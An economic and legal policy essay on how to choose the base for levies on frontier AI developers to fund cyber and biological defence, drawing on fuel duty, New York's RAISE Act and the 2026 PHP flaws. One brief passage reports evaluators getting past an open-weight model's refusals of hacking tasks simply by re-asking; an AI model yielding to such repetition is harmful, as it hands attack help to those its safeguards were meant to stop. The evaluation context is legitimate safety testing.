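# Choosing the base for levies on frontier AI developers

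## What is a levy base, and how can one be judged?

A levy is a compulsory payment that a public authority collects from a defined group, often to fund something connected with what the group does. Governments and researchers have proposed levies on the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, to fund defences against what those models make possible, such as faster cyberattacks, easier fraud and help with biological weapons. Any such levy needs a base, which is the measured quantity used to calculate each company's contribution. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists many possible charges, including charges on data-centre electricity, imported chips, personal data, AI revenue and layoffs, with payers ranging from cloud providers to heirs. Most of these charges have little to do with defence. Fewer bases might be used to fund it: the computing that goes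 into a model, the developer's revenue, the number of users, the model's capabilities as shown by tests, an estimate of expected losses like one an insurer would make, and the developer's record of past incidents.

Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so some laws identify these companies by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Some developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download and run. The difference matters for defence because a developer can cut off an abusive customer's access to its servers but cannot recall a file people have already copied.

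A levy of this kind would help to meet the defensive burden, which is the extra cost that others must bear to protect themselves because a given model exists or is available. For example, a hospital may have to patch its software within hours instead of weeks because a new model finds security flaws quickly. The hospital pays for the extra staff whether or not anyone attacks it, and the developer pays nothing. Faivre and Cen (2026) describe this pattern for cyberattacks in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. They separate the direct losses from attacks, the legal costs, and the costs of insurance and of hardening systems against the next attack, and they argue that all of these fall mainly on victims and institutions, not on the firms that release the models. The hardening costs are the closest to the defensive burden, which does not include damage from successful attacks.

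### Fuel duty as an example

Fuel duty, in effect a charge on driving, illustrates the base, rate and payer of a levy. In the United Kingdom, its base is the litre of fuel. Its rate, the amount due per unit of the base, is 52.95p for petrol and diesel, according to the government's tax note *Amended Fuel Duty rates* (2026). The duty on a 40-litre tank is therefore £21.18. The rate includes a temporary 5p cut, which HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) extended to July 2027. The legal payer is the company that produces or imports the fuel.

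Suppose the Treasury exempted anyone who bought no more than 1,000 litres a year. That figure would be a threshold, a value of the base at which the rules change. A driver who bought 1,001 litres would owe 53p if the duty applied only to litres above the threshold, but £530 if crossing it made every litre taxable. The second kind of threshold, where a small change in the base causes a large change in payment, is called a notch. Few people would knowingly buy litre 1,001, and many would avoid the duty by putting further purchases in a spouse's name. Faivre and Cen expect companies to behave similarly, restructuring or reclassifying their activities to stay just below a cutoff.

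Litres are also a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that the authority charges for in place of the harm itself. The duty is aimed at exhaust fumes, traffic jams and worn roads.

### Sharing a bill and pricing a harm

A levy can do either of two jobs, and they make different demands on the base.

A cost-sharing levy divides a fixed budget among payers. Each contribution is the budget multiplied by the payer's share of the total base:

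contribution = budget × (payer's base ÷ sum of all payers' bases)

When a levy must raise a fixed sum, a reduction in one payer's share raises everyone else's. Suppose three developers must raise $100 million between them, and their bases measure 50, 30 and 20 units, so they pay $50 million, $30 million and $20 million. If the largest finds a way to report 25 units instead of 50, the total base drops to 75, and the bills become roughly $33.3 million, $40 million and $26.7 million. The largest developer saves $16.7 million, and its two competitors together pay that much more, although they have changed nothing.

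The rate of a corrective levy is meant to equal the harm done by each unit, so that payers take that harm into account when they decide how much to do. Economists at the Institute for Fiscal Studies in London say that a motoring tax should ideally target the outside costs of driving, or something close to them, and should equal the marginal external cost, the cost one more unit of driving imposes on other people. The revenue from a corrective levy is incidental. At a rate of $1 million a unit, the developer that went from 50 units to 25 would pay $25 million, the other two would pay the same as before, and the authority would collect $75 million instead of $100 million. The lost revenue is a sign that the levy worked if the developer really halved the harm, but if it only relabelled some of its activity, the authority has lost money while the relabelled activity continues untaxed.

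Electric cars show how the same base, fuel, can work well for taxing emissions and badly for sharing out the cost of the roads. The government's *Consultation on the introduction of Electric Vehicle Excise Duty (eVED)* warned that by 2030 around one in five car drivers would pay no fuel duty, while other motorists would still pay an average of £480 a year. That is the right result for a tax on exhaust emissions, since a car that burns no fuel should owe nothing, but a charge for the roads should also cover electric cars, because they too wear down the surface and take up space. The government took the second view and, under the policy paper *Electric Vehicle Excise Duty (eVED)* (2026), will charge fully electric cars 3p a mile and plug-in hybrids 1.5p from April 2028. Sharing the cost more fairly will mean higher emissions than otherwise, though apparently not by much. The Office for Budget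 Responsibility, the UK's official forecaster, expected the charge and related measures to reduce electric car sales by about 120,000 up to 2030–31, or 2% of the total.

A levy base can track one harm almost perfectly and still miss most of the harm an activity causes. Fuel duty has this flaw even as a corrective tax. A car's carbon emissions depend entirely on how much fuel it burns, but congestion depends on when and where people drive. The IFS's *Fuel for thought* contrasts a night-time drive in the countryside, which holds up nobody, with a rush-hour drive through a city. The duty per litre is the same for both. The IFS's *A road map for motoring taxation* (2019) rates fuel duties as very well targeted at emissions but poor at capturing congestion, with rates too high for the first and much too low for the second. Congestion makes up 80% of the costs that driving imposes on wider society,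 according to an IFS estimate reported in the RAC Foundation's *Think tank offers thoughts on road pricing* (2019).

### Matching the base to a purpose

Faivre and Cen, of Carnegie Mellon University, make a general version of this argument about AI. They hold that policymakers should start with a specific harm and a specific purpose, and only then choose what to tax. They distinguish three purposes.

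The first purpose is correction. The base should be the harmful activity or its closest measurable stand-in, and the payer should still be able to reduce it. A charge on a decision that a company can no longer change will only raise money. The second purpose is redistribution, moving money from those who gain from AI to those who bear its costs. The base can then be a measure of those gains, such as profits or revenue, even if it does not track each harmful act. The third purpose is funding oversight, including inspectors, auditors, testing and incident reporting. For this, Faivre and Cen suggest that the base might reflect the scale or type of activity that creates the need for supervision, such as frontier training compute. They compare such a levy to the fees that tobacco companies pay towards their own regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration.

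A levy for defence can fall under more than one of these headings. When the money goes to hospitals and banks that have had to harden their systems, the levy is mostly redistribution. When it pays a public agency to test models and warn of new threats, it looks more like funding for oversight. If the rate follows the burden closely enough, the levy also serves as correction, because it gives developers a reason to make models that are cheaper to defend against. In the first two cases, the statute matters a good deal because, as Faivre and Cen point out, revenue can end up in unrelated spending unless the law reserves it.

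Faivre and Cen lean towards taxes on unusually high profits to address the dangers of very large models, though they decline to recommend one instrument over the others. They concede that such taxes do not price any particular harm, but they consider the alternative, liability that begins above a certain model size or amount of training compute, to be brittle and easy to avoid by restructuring. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no US federal corporate income tax. For now, a levy on profits would therefore collect nothing from these three leading developers, however large the burden their models create.

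### Who bears the cost

The party that legally owes a levy may not be the one that bears its cost. Producers and importers owe fuel duty, but they ordinarily pass it on to motorists in the pump price. An AI developer could likewise raise its subscription prices. If a levy adds $1 to the cost of a unit of service and the price rises by 80 cents, customers bear four-fifths of the levy. The split depends on how easily customers can go elsewhere or do without, compared with how easily sellers can cut back. Faivre and Cen do not treat passing on the cost as a defect in a corrective tax, because higher prices reduce demand for the harmful activity. It is harder to accept in a cost-sharing levy, where a hospital that subscribes to a model could end up paying part of the contribution meant to relieve it. The choice of base has some influence on how much is passed on. A charge on each request raises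 the cost of every further sale, whereas a charge on a finished training run does not, so the developer has less immediate reason to raise its prices, though it would still want to recover the money over several years.

### Four tests

Four tests help to judge a base for a levy that pays for defence.

The most important criterion is whether the base follows the defensive burden. If one model costs society twice as much to defend against as another, its developer should owe about twice as much. A cost-sharing levy only needs to get these proportions between payers right. A corrective levy also needs a base that falls when a developer reduces the burden and rises when the developer adds to it.

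A base can also be judged by how much it would cost a developer to shrink the measured quantity without reducing the burden. Faivre and Cen give several examples of such manipulation. A tax on requests that businesses send to someone else's model would encourage large customers to build their own. A tax on buying data-centre computing would encourage companies to own data centres. Where liability depends on a legal definition of "AI" or "developer", a company may escape it by relabelling a product or splitting itself into several firms.

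A base also needs a separate test for whether it overcharges low-risk firms, because it may follow the burden well on average while overcharging a whole class of harmless payers. The motorist on the empty country road, for example, is harmless as far as congestion goes. In AI, Faivre and Cen worry about companies that train an existing model a little further for their own field. A tax on all training would fall on them too, and might push them towards off-the-shelf models that suit their customers less well.

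Last, an authority must be able to measure and audit the base. The new mileage charge does reasonably well here, because drivers will report an odometer reading and the government intends to check it against the mileage that garages already record at the annual roadworthiness test. Utilities meter data-centre electricity, but Faivre and Cen point out that separating AI use from a data centre's other uses is much harder.

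These tests conflict, and the mileage charge shows one reason why. An odometer is easy to check, but it doesn't record when or where the car was driven, so drivers pay the same 3p a mile at midnight and at rush hour. The IFS has long favoured charges that vary by time and place, which would follow congestion far better but would require the authority to know where each car had been. The gap between what matters and what an official can count is even wider for AI models. The burden depends on what a model can do and who gets hold of it, and before any misuse happens it is hard to forecast which capabilities attackers will exploit or who the attackers will be. An auditor can check operations, dollars and perhaps users, but someone has to estimate the burden, and the developer who will receive the bill holds much of the evidence for that estimate.

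A second conflict is between protecting low-risk firms and preventing avoidance. The obvious way to spare low-risk firms is to set a threshold, but larger firms can then try to stay below it. Removing the threshold prevents this but makes small firms pay the levy. Firms can also exploit finer adjustments. Faivre and Cen consider a lower tax on systems that score well on safety benchmarks, which would match the charge more closely to risk, but they warn that firms might pass the tests while changing little about the underlying risk.

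How much weight each test deserves depends on what the levy is for. Under a cost-sharing levy, manipulation is especially unfair because honest competitors make up the difference, though this also gives them a reason to report it. Under a corrective levy, competitors lose nothing directly when one firm underreports, so the authority has to find the evasion itself. The fit between base and burden matters most under a corrective levy, because developers will cut back on whatever the authority charges for, even if that doesn't reduce the hospital's security bill.

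## What charges do frontier AI developers already face, and on what base?

New York will charge large frontier developers for the cost of administering its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Under section 1428 of the final text published by the New York State Senate, the state's Department of Financial Services will divide that cost among these developers "in pro rata shares".

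This makes it a cost-sharing levy, but "pro rata" only means "in proportion", and section 1428 does not specify what the shares are proportional to. The base could be revenue, training compute, the number of models or the number of companies. Section 1429 allows the office that runs the Act to make the rules it needs, so the legislature in effect left the choice of base to that office.

That office, DIGIT, opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers have until the new year to sign up, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide from later that month, lists assessments among the items companies should track but gives no formula, rate or due date.

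### Who has to pay

A developer owes a share only if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any further training by the developer. The developer and its affiliates (companies under common control with it) must also have had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The developer can be headquartered anywhere, as long as someone develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in New York.

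A developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold must still publish basic information about its models and report serious incidents, but it pays nothing towards the office that reads the reports. For example, a start-up with $50 million in sales could train a model with more than 10^26 operations and release its weights. Hospitals and banks might spend heavily to protect themselves against what people do with the model, and the start-up would pay none of that cost.

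Counting affiliates' revenue stops a company from avoiding the charge by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with few sales of its own. It also means a company can count as large because of its advertising business, however little it earns from AI.

Governor Kathy Hochul first signed the Act in December 2025 with a different threshold. That version defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing to train such models (bill S. 6953-B, New York State Senate website). Hochul complained in a memorandum that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

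The move from spending to revenue matters because developers usually spend on training before they have anything to sell. A company that had spent $2 billion on training and sold nothing would have counted as large under the December version but does not under the amended one. A company can also drop below a revenue threshold after a bad year, which cannot happen with a running total of spending. Lawmakers have since proposed a bill, known as RAISE Act 2.0, that would also cover developers whose spending on models exceeded $1 billion over a three-year period, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*.

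### Splitting a $10 million bill

Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and four developers must pay for it. Each developer's share would depend heavily on the missing base.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Frontier models | Equal shares | Shares by revenue | Shares by number of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60bn | 2 | $2.5m | $6m | $2m |
| B | $30bn | 5 | $2.5m | $3m | $5m |
| C | $9bn | 1 | $2.5m | $0.9m | $1m |
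| D | $1bn | 2 | $2.5m | $0.1m | $2m |

Under equal shares, Developer D pays 0.25% of its revenue, 25 times the 0.01% that every developer pays under revenue shares. Developer A pays about 0.004% under equal shares.

There is a case for equal shares, though they look harsh on D. Revenue is a better guide to what a company can afford than to how much supervision it needs, because the office's work does not grow in proportion to a developer's sales. The office handles one registration from each large developer and normally four summaries a year of the risks from the developer's internal use of its models, whether the company earns $1 billion or $60 billion. Other work probably depends more on how many models a company releases, which would favour the last column.

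The choice also determines how much a developer's bill jumps at the $500 million threshold. Suppose a fifth developer's revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million. With equal shares, its bill would go from nothing to $2 million, as much as the extra revenue. With revenue shares, it would owe about $50,000. A company close to the threshold would therefore have a reason to hold back sales under equal shares, but very little under revenue shares. But if RAISE Act 2.0 brought in a company that spends heavily and has no revenue, that company would still owe nothing under revenue shares.

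Any base except a head count of developers requires data about each developer. The Act requires a developer to disclose its names, addresses, main owners and contacts when it registers, but not its revenue or training compute. The office can demand further information, but it would probably need to collect it more often than every two years, the Act's ordinary renewal period, because revenue and the number of models can change a good deal in a year.

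The penalties are modest for companies of this size. The office can charge $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file or to correct false information, plus an amount equal to the assessments owed. If assessments were allocated by share of revenue, developer A would save about $1.7 million in a year by reporting $30 billion instead of $60 billion. The daily penalties for leaving the false figure uncorrected for that year would total $365,000.

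### What the assessment pays for

The sums in the example are realistic. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that New York's budget sets aside $10.4 million to implement the Act, to be spent on IT systems and a team to monitor compliance. Section 1428 lets the department recover its operating expenses for administering the Act, including indirect costs. The assessment therefore funds oversight, in Faivre and Cen's terms. It might cover the staff who review incident reports, but not a hospital's security upgrades or a bank's fraud controls.

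Defenders may benefit indirectly, because the office can pass incident reports to other public bodies and, from 2028, must produce an annual report on incidents and model safety. Independent testing would probably help them more, but New York is paying for much of that separately. Infobae reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety plans. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital, more than five times the budget for implementing the Act.

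Illinois has passed a similar law that includes independent compliance audits from 2027. Developers will presumably pay for those audits, but this cost is not a levy, because a public authority does not collect the money and cannot spend it on anything else.

### Proposals with other bases

Politicians, companies and scientific bodies have proposed other charges on AI, most of which would not pay for defence. Two use revenue as the base. The Australian Academy of Science has suggested a levy of 2.5%, and Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, has called for a revenue levy to support culture. A 2.5% levy on the revenue of the four invented developers would raise $2.5 billion, 250 times the cost of the office in the example. An unfair split that costs a company $2 million under the New York assessment could cost it hundreds of millions under a levy of that size.

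A bill from September 2026 would tax tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write, so its base measures use. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a tax on equity, or ownership of the companies. Equity is a better base for redistribution than for correcting harm, because a company's value reflects what investors expect it to earn rather than what others must spend to protect themselves. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed a tax based on energy, which a developer could reduce by buying more efficient chips without changing what its models can do for an attacker.

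Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund starts with how the money would be spent. AI companies would contribute towards retraining workers and towards infrastructure such as the electricity grid. Neither Kelly's fund nor Mensch's levy is meant to help a hospital pay its security bill. A tax on revenue, tokens, equity or energy could help, but only if lawmakers reserved the money for it.

The idea of an "AI superfund" comes closest to paying for defence. It is named after the fund that the US Congress set up in 1980 to clean up toxic waste sites, financed largely by taxes on crude oil and certain chemicals. A refinery paid by the barrel whether or not its own waste had leaked, so the tax base was a proxy for the damage. An AI fund that copied this scheme would pay after something had gone wrong, so it would not cover organisations that prepare for an attack and never suffer one, which bear much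 of the defensive burden.

Sanders, Warren and Kelly all caucus with the Democrats, who will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. The Democrats will lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, so a new federal tax would in practice need President Trump's signature. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) suggest in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the states may move faster than Congress on AI.

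### A fee or a tax?

The law also limits which bases a government can use. A fee covers the cost of providing a service or supervising the payer, and the total collected has to stay close to that cost. A tax raises money for public purposes and need not give the payer anything in return. Legislatures often let agencies set fees but are less willing to delegate the power to tax.

The US Supreme Court made this distinction in *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had tried to recover its costs by charging cable companies 30 cents a year for each subscriber. The Court held that the agency could charge companies for the value they received from regulation, but not for benefits to the public. It read the agency's powers narrowly because charging for public benefits would have looked like a tax.

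The same difficulty is greater for a defence levy, because its main beneficiaries are hospitals, banks and other potential victims. New York's assessment is easier to defend as a fee, since the developers that pay it are the ones the office supervises. If the state used the same section to fund security upgrades across its hospitals, it would have a much harder time describing the charge as a cost of administering the Act. If the charge were treated as a tax, the open phrase "pro rata shares" would be a serious weakness, because New York's constitution requires any law that delegates the taxing power to specify the types of tax allowed.

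Congress has more freedom to delegate. In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld charges on pipeline operators that funded a federal safety programme. Congress had let the Department of Transportation base the charges on volume carried and distance, pipeline length, revenue, or a combination of these, and had capped the total at 105% of the programme's funding. The Court ruled that even if the charges were taxes, the ordinary test for delegation applied, which requires Congress to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow.

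The Court went further in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). US telephone companies pay a percentage of their interstate and international revenue into a fund that subsidises services for rural areas, low-income households, schools and libraries. The FCC sets the percentage every quarter, and the revenue base has been shrinking. Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that Congress had given away its taxing power because the statute set neither a rate nor a cap on the total. The Court rejected this argument six to three. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that Congress had told the FCC to collect an amount "sufficient" for the programme, which ruled out collecting too much as well as too little, and that the statute gave enough guidance on whom the programme should serve and what it should pay for.

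Congress could therefore probably create an AI defence levy without fixing the rate in advance. The safest law would name the payers, describe the defensive work the money may fund and bar the agency from collecting more than that work requires. A general instruction to make AI companies pay for the harm they cause would be riskier, because the agency would then decide both the size of the programme and who pays for it. The ruling concerns the federal Constitution, so it does not settle what state legislatures may delegate under state constitutions.

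In the European Union, whether a levy counts as a fee or a tax can decide whether it passes. The EU's treaties generally require all 27 member states to agree to tax measures, while most other rules for the single market need only a qualified majority of states and the consent of the European Parliament. A handful of governments blocked the European Commission's 2018 proposal for a 3% tax on certain digital revenues. The EU was able to create an annual fee for supervising very large online platforms because it passed the fee as part of an ordinary regulation, though the fee's calculation from user numbers was later challenged in court. A fee to cover the supervision of frontier developers could be passed the same way. A revenue levy to pay for hospitals' defences would probably need unanimity, although individual countries could introduce their own, as France did with its tax on digital services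 in 2019.

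## What makes one model costlier to defend against than another?

A levy for defence, whether lawmakers call it a fee or a tax, should fall most heavily on the developers whose models cost others the most to defend against. The PHP flaws of October 2026 are a good example of how those costs arise, because organisations around the world had to act at once and no single developer was responsible.

### The PHP flaws

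PHP is a programming language used on the servers of about 70% of websites. The PHP Foundation, the non-profit that maintains it, had known since 2024 about a weakness in how PHP handles memory but had not found a way to exploit or fix it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). On 30 July 2026, at the Foundation's request, researchers at Calif, a Californian security firm, began auditing PHP with OpenAI's tools. By 11 August one of them had found a flaw that would let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

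Wiz, a security company owned by Google, also found the flaws independently. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* reports that Wiz used Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Legal 500's *PHP2Shell* (2026) counts three teams that separately developed working attacks between August and September.

Fixing a longstanding PHP vulnerability found by AI required major changes to PHP's core. The work took about 15 people several weeks, according to TIME's account as relayed in UA.News' *AI found a longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*. After details leaked, PHP's developers released the fix on 21 October, a day earlier than planned.

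Everyone who ran PHP then had to install the fix or go offline. A minister told the House of Lords that 32 UK government services were unavailable and four were partly unavailable, mostly as a precaution (LBC, *Thirty-two Government services offline amid PHP cybersecurity issue*). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sent 50,000 notifications to businesses and other organisations (News, *UK government reports disruption to 32 services amid cybersecurity issue*, 2026). Dutch hospitals, the Port of Rotterdam, the Japanese bank Mitsubishi UFJ and the airline ANA were among those that suspended websites or online services (The National, *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings*, 2026).

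The cost was spread over so many organisations that it is hard to total. An early count found about 45.7 million vulnerable installations, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. If each took ten minutes of work at $50 an hour, patching them all would cost about $380 million. This illustrative figure could easily be too high, because hosting companies update many machines at once. Webglobe, for example, needed about three hours to update the supported versions of PHP on its 1,200 servers, according to its technical chief in Lupa.cz's *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe*. But his team had to write its own fixes for the oldest versions, and installing those took all of the next day. The estimate also leaves out the cost of closed websites and of checking for intruders. Some of the work had to be repeated less than a month later, after another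 round of critical PHP updates described in Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws*.

Very little of the known cost came from successful attacks. According to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, three weeks after the fix there had been millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some experts thought the threat overblown. The attacks are harder to carry out on a live system than in a demonstration. The emergency patching and shutdowns probably prevented some break-ins too, though it is hard to know how many.

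### Was finding the flaws first a harm or a service?

The weakness had been in PHP for over a decade, and Wiz researcher Sagi Tzadik told WIRED that no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one", a remark repeated in The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. One could argue that AI created this problem, because the flaw was harmless until someone used a model on it. OpenAI replies that attackers will eventually get similar models, so defenders should find and repair such flaws before then.

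OpenAI has the stronger argument about the search itself. Three teams found the flaws within weeks of each other, so an attacker with a comparable model could plausibly have found them too. Someone tried to exploit them on 17 October, four days before the fix, though it is unclear how that person learned of them. Given that the models existed, finding the flaws first was a service. But the flaws were urgent because the models existed, and the models' developers did not pay for the patching that followed. A levy should therefore be based on a model's ability to find flaws, not on the number of flaws researchers report, because charging per reported flaw would discourage the searches that protect everyone else.

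Even helpful searches take up other people's time. OpenAI ran the PHP audit under Patch the Planet, a programme to secure open-source software. In its first week, it produced 64 proposed code changes and 51 reports across 19 projects, according to *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) by Trail of Bits, a security firm that works on the programme. Volunteers who maintain such software must separate real flaws from plausible false alarms. Trail of Bits engineers help them do this, but other people who send AI-generated reports may not.

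A developer could also object that much of the PHP bill was the fault of the software's users. When the flaws became public, 73% of PHP installations were running unsupported versions, according to Tom's Hardware. Their owners had put off maintenance for years, which is partly why they suddenly had to catch up. This justifies reducing the share that developers should pay, but not to zero, since hospitals that had kept their systems current also had to patch in a hurry.

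### Five parts of the burden

A model adds to the cost of defence only if it lets people do harm that existing tools don't, or makes harm much easier to do. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests powerful models for the government, reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a well-protected simulated company network in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra therefore made a new kind of attack possible, and GPT-6.2 Astra made it cheaper. The test had no human defenders and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so it does not prove that real companies would fall as easily. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre still told organisations to revisit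 their risk assessments, and that work adds to the cost of defence.

The burden also depends on who can access the model. A developer might offer it to a few vetted security firms, sell it to anyone with a credit card or release its weights. Access is separate from the number of users, because an open-weight model with few users is still available to every attacker.

Safeguards can stop people who have access to a model from using its dangerous abilities. Developers monitor use, ban abusers and train models to refuse harmful requests, but some of these measures are weak and others can't be enforced once the weights are public. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got round the refusals by asking again a few times.

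The number of users affects how often people misuse a model. The cost of defending against a model also depends on how soon equivalent models spread, because restrictions on one model stop protecting people once an unrestricted model can do the same things.

### Burdens driven by capability and by reach

These five parts matter to different degrees for different threats. A burden is capability-driven if it depends on the most dangerous thing the model lets anyone do, and hardly at all on how many people use it. A burden is reach-driven if it grows roughly in proportion to use. If twice as many people used the same model with the same safeguards, the cost of defence would barely change for a capability-driven burden but would roughly double for a reach-driven one.

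The cost of emergency patching depends on what a model can do, not on how many people use it. A hospital has to fix a security flaw in its servers whether one criminal or a thousand could exploit it. Biological defence is similar, since a country needs detection systems and medical countermeasures even if only one group could make a dangerous pathogen.

Scams, impersonation and synthetic media (fake images, audio and video) are mostly reach-driven. A bank has to investigate each fraudulent payment, and a platform has to find and remove each fake image. Each additional scammer adds a little to the cost, so the total depends largely on how many there are. These harms usually need only ordinary abilities, such as fluent writing or a convincing voice, which many models have.

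A simple formula puts the two together:

defensive burden = capability-driven cost + (cost per user × number of users)

Suppose a specialist hacking model has 20,000 users and a capability-driven cost of $100 million, and a popular chatbot has 200 million users and a capability-driven cost of $10 million. If each user adds an average of $1 in reach-driven cost, the total cost of defending against the hacking model is about $100 million, and the total for the chatbot is $210 million. The chatbot has 10,000 times as many users but costs only about twice as much to defend against. Doubling the users of both would add $20,000 to the total for the hacking model and $200 million to the total for the chatbot.

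Safeguards also reduce some kinds of burden more than others. A filter that blocks 90% of harmful requests would cut the volume of scams by about 90% if scammers did not try again. It does much less against a determined attacker who needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting through, the attacker will succeed at least once in 30 attempts about 96% of the time. The filter delays the attacker and gives the developer a chance to spot them, but defenders would still have to patch.

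Real threats can create both kinds of cost. The cost of patching PHP was driven by capability, but the cost of filtering millions of hostile requests was partly due to their volume. The distinction therefore applies to individual costs, not to whole categories such as "cyber".

### What the UK is spending

In October 2026 the British government announced a package of around £600 million for AI, which CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* breaks down. About £415 million of it is clearly for defence or for testing models:

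| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Extra money for AISI | £120m |
| Laboratory using AI to detect biological threats | £100m |
| Countermeasures against pathogens | £65m |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m |

The vulnerability centre will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and the Cyber Shield will use AI agents to defend networks, according to ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026). Much of the remaining money will go to research, robotics and other industrial aims. Taxpayers will fund the package, though OpenAI and Anthropic have offered model credits for the biosecurity work.

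These sums are a useful guide to the size of a national defence budget, but they don't measure the whole burden well. They leave out what hospitals and companies spend on their own systems, and they include some spending that would be worthwhile even without AI, because natural pathogens and human hackers are dangerous too.

Nearly all of the £415 million is for capability-driven threats. Since February 2025, AISI has had a criminal misuse team that studies crimes such as fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse (DSIT, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*). But no item in the table is specifically for scams or synthetic media, and most of the cost of these falls on banks, platforms and victims. A levy that only reimbursed the government for this package would do little for them.

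Software maintainers can receive far smaller sums. In May 2026, The PHP Foundation (2026) announced a security post to lead its response to AI-found flaws across the PHP community. A grant would fund one person for six months.

### How long defenders have

Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix flaws before models of similar ability become freely available. In July 2026 AISI estimated how long this takes for cyber tasks. The best open-weight models performed about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

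AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, from exercises for technically minded beginners to problems for experts. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also used a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

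The gap may be wider for the newest abilities. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would soon match the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. Shortly afterwards, AISI and its US counterpart found that Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, was significantly below the latest frontier models (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 still beat GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

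A four-month lag would leave little time to install a fix that took as long as PHP's. The public fix came just over ten weeks after Calif discovered the flaw on 11 August. Even if researchers found such a flaw on the day the closed model came out, everyone else would have about seven weeks to install the fix. Nearly a week after the PHP fix, 32.5 million services were still running vulnerable versions, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026), and the rate of patching had already fallen sharply.

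### Who pays for a cost that developers share?

Suppose defenders must spend $100 million once any widely available model can find a certain kind of flaw. The first developer to release such a model adds $100 million to the burden. A competitor that releases an equivalent model on the same terms a few months later adds almost nothing, because the defences are already in place. The average burden is $50 million per developer, but the marginal burden, the extra cost each developer causes, is $100 million for the first and close to zero for the second.

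A follower may cause most of the cost of defence if it releases weights that anyone can download and the leader kept its model behind strong safeguards. If the follower would have reached the same capabilities within four months anyway, the leader has mainly brought the cost forward and given defenders less time.

Charging each developer the amount its absence would save does not solve the problem. If two models are equivalent, removing either would save nothing, so both developers would owe nothing and the $100 million would remain unpaid.

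The Shapley value is one way to divide the whole cost among developers. Each developer pays the average of what it would add to the cost over all possible orders of arrival. Suppose defending against Developer A's model alone would cost $100 million and defending against Developer B's alone would cost $60 million, but defending against both would cost $120 million because $40 million of the work is the same. If A arrives first, A adds $100 million and B adds $20 million. If B arrives first, each adds $60 million. A therefore pays $80 million and B pays $40 million.

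A's share = ($100m + $60m) ÷ 2 = $80m

B's share = ($20m + $60m) ÷ 2 = $40m

In effect, each developer pays for the work that only its own model makes necessary, plus half of the common $40 million. Other rules give different answers:

| Rule | A pays | B pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added cost in actual order, A first | $100m | $20m | $120m |
| Equal shares | $60m | $60m | $120m |
| In proportion to the cost each would create alone | $75m | $45m | $120m |
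| Shapley value | $80m | $40m | $120m |
| What each developer's absence would save | $60m | $20m | $80m |

The costs do not determine which rule is right. Charging by order of arrival assigns the cost of the common work to the developer that first made it necessary, but lets later developers pay less. The Shapley value treats A and B alike whichever came first, which seems fairer if both were racing towards the same ability. But it can charge a newcomer for a burden it did not increase. If a third equivalent developer joined the two in the earlier $100 million example, it would owe $33.3 million despite adding nothing to the cost.

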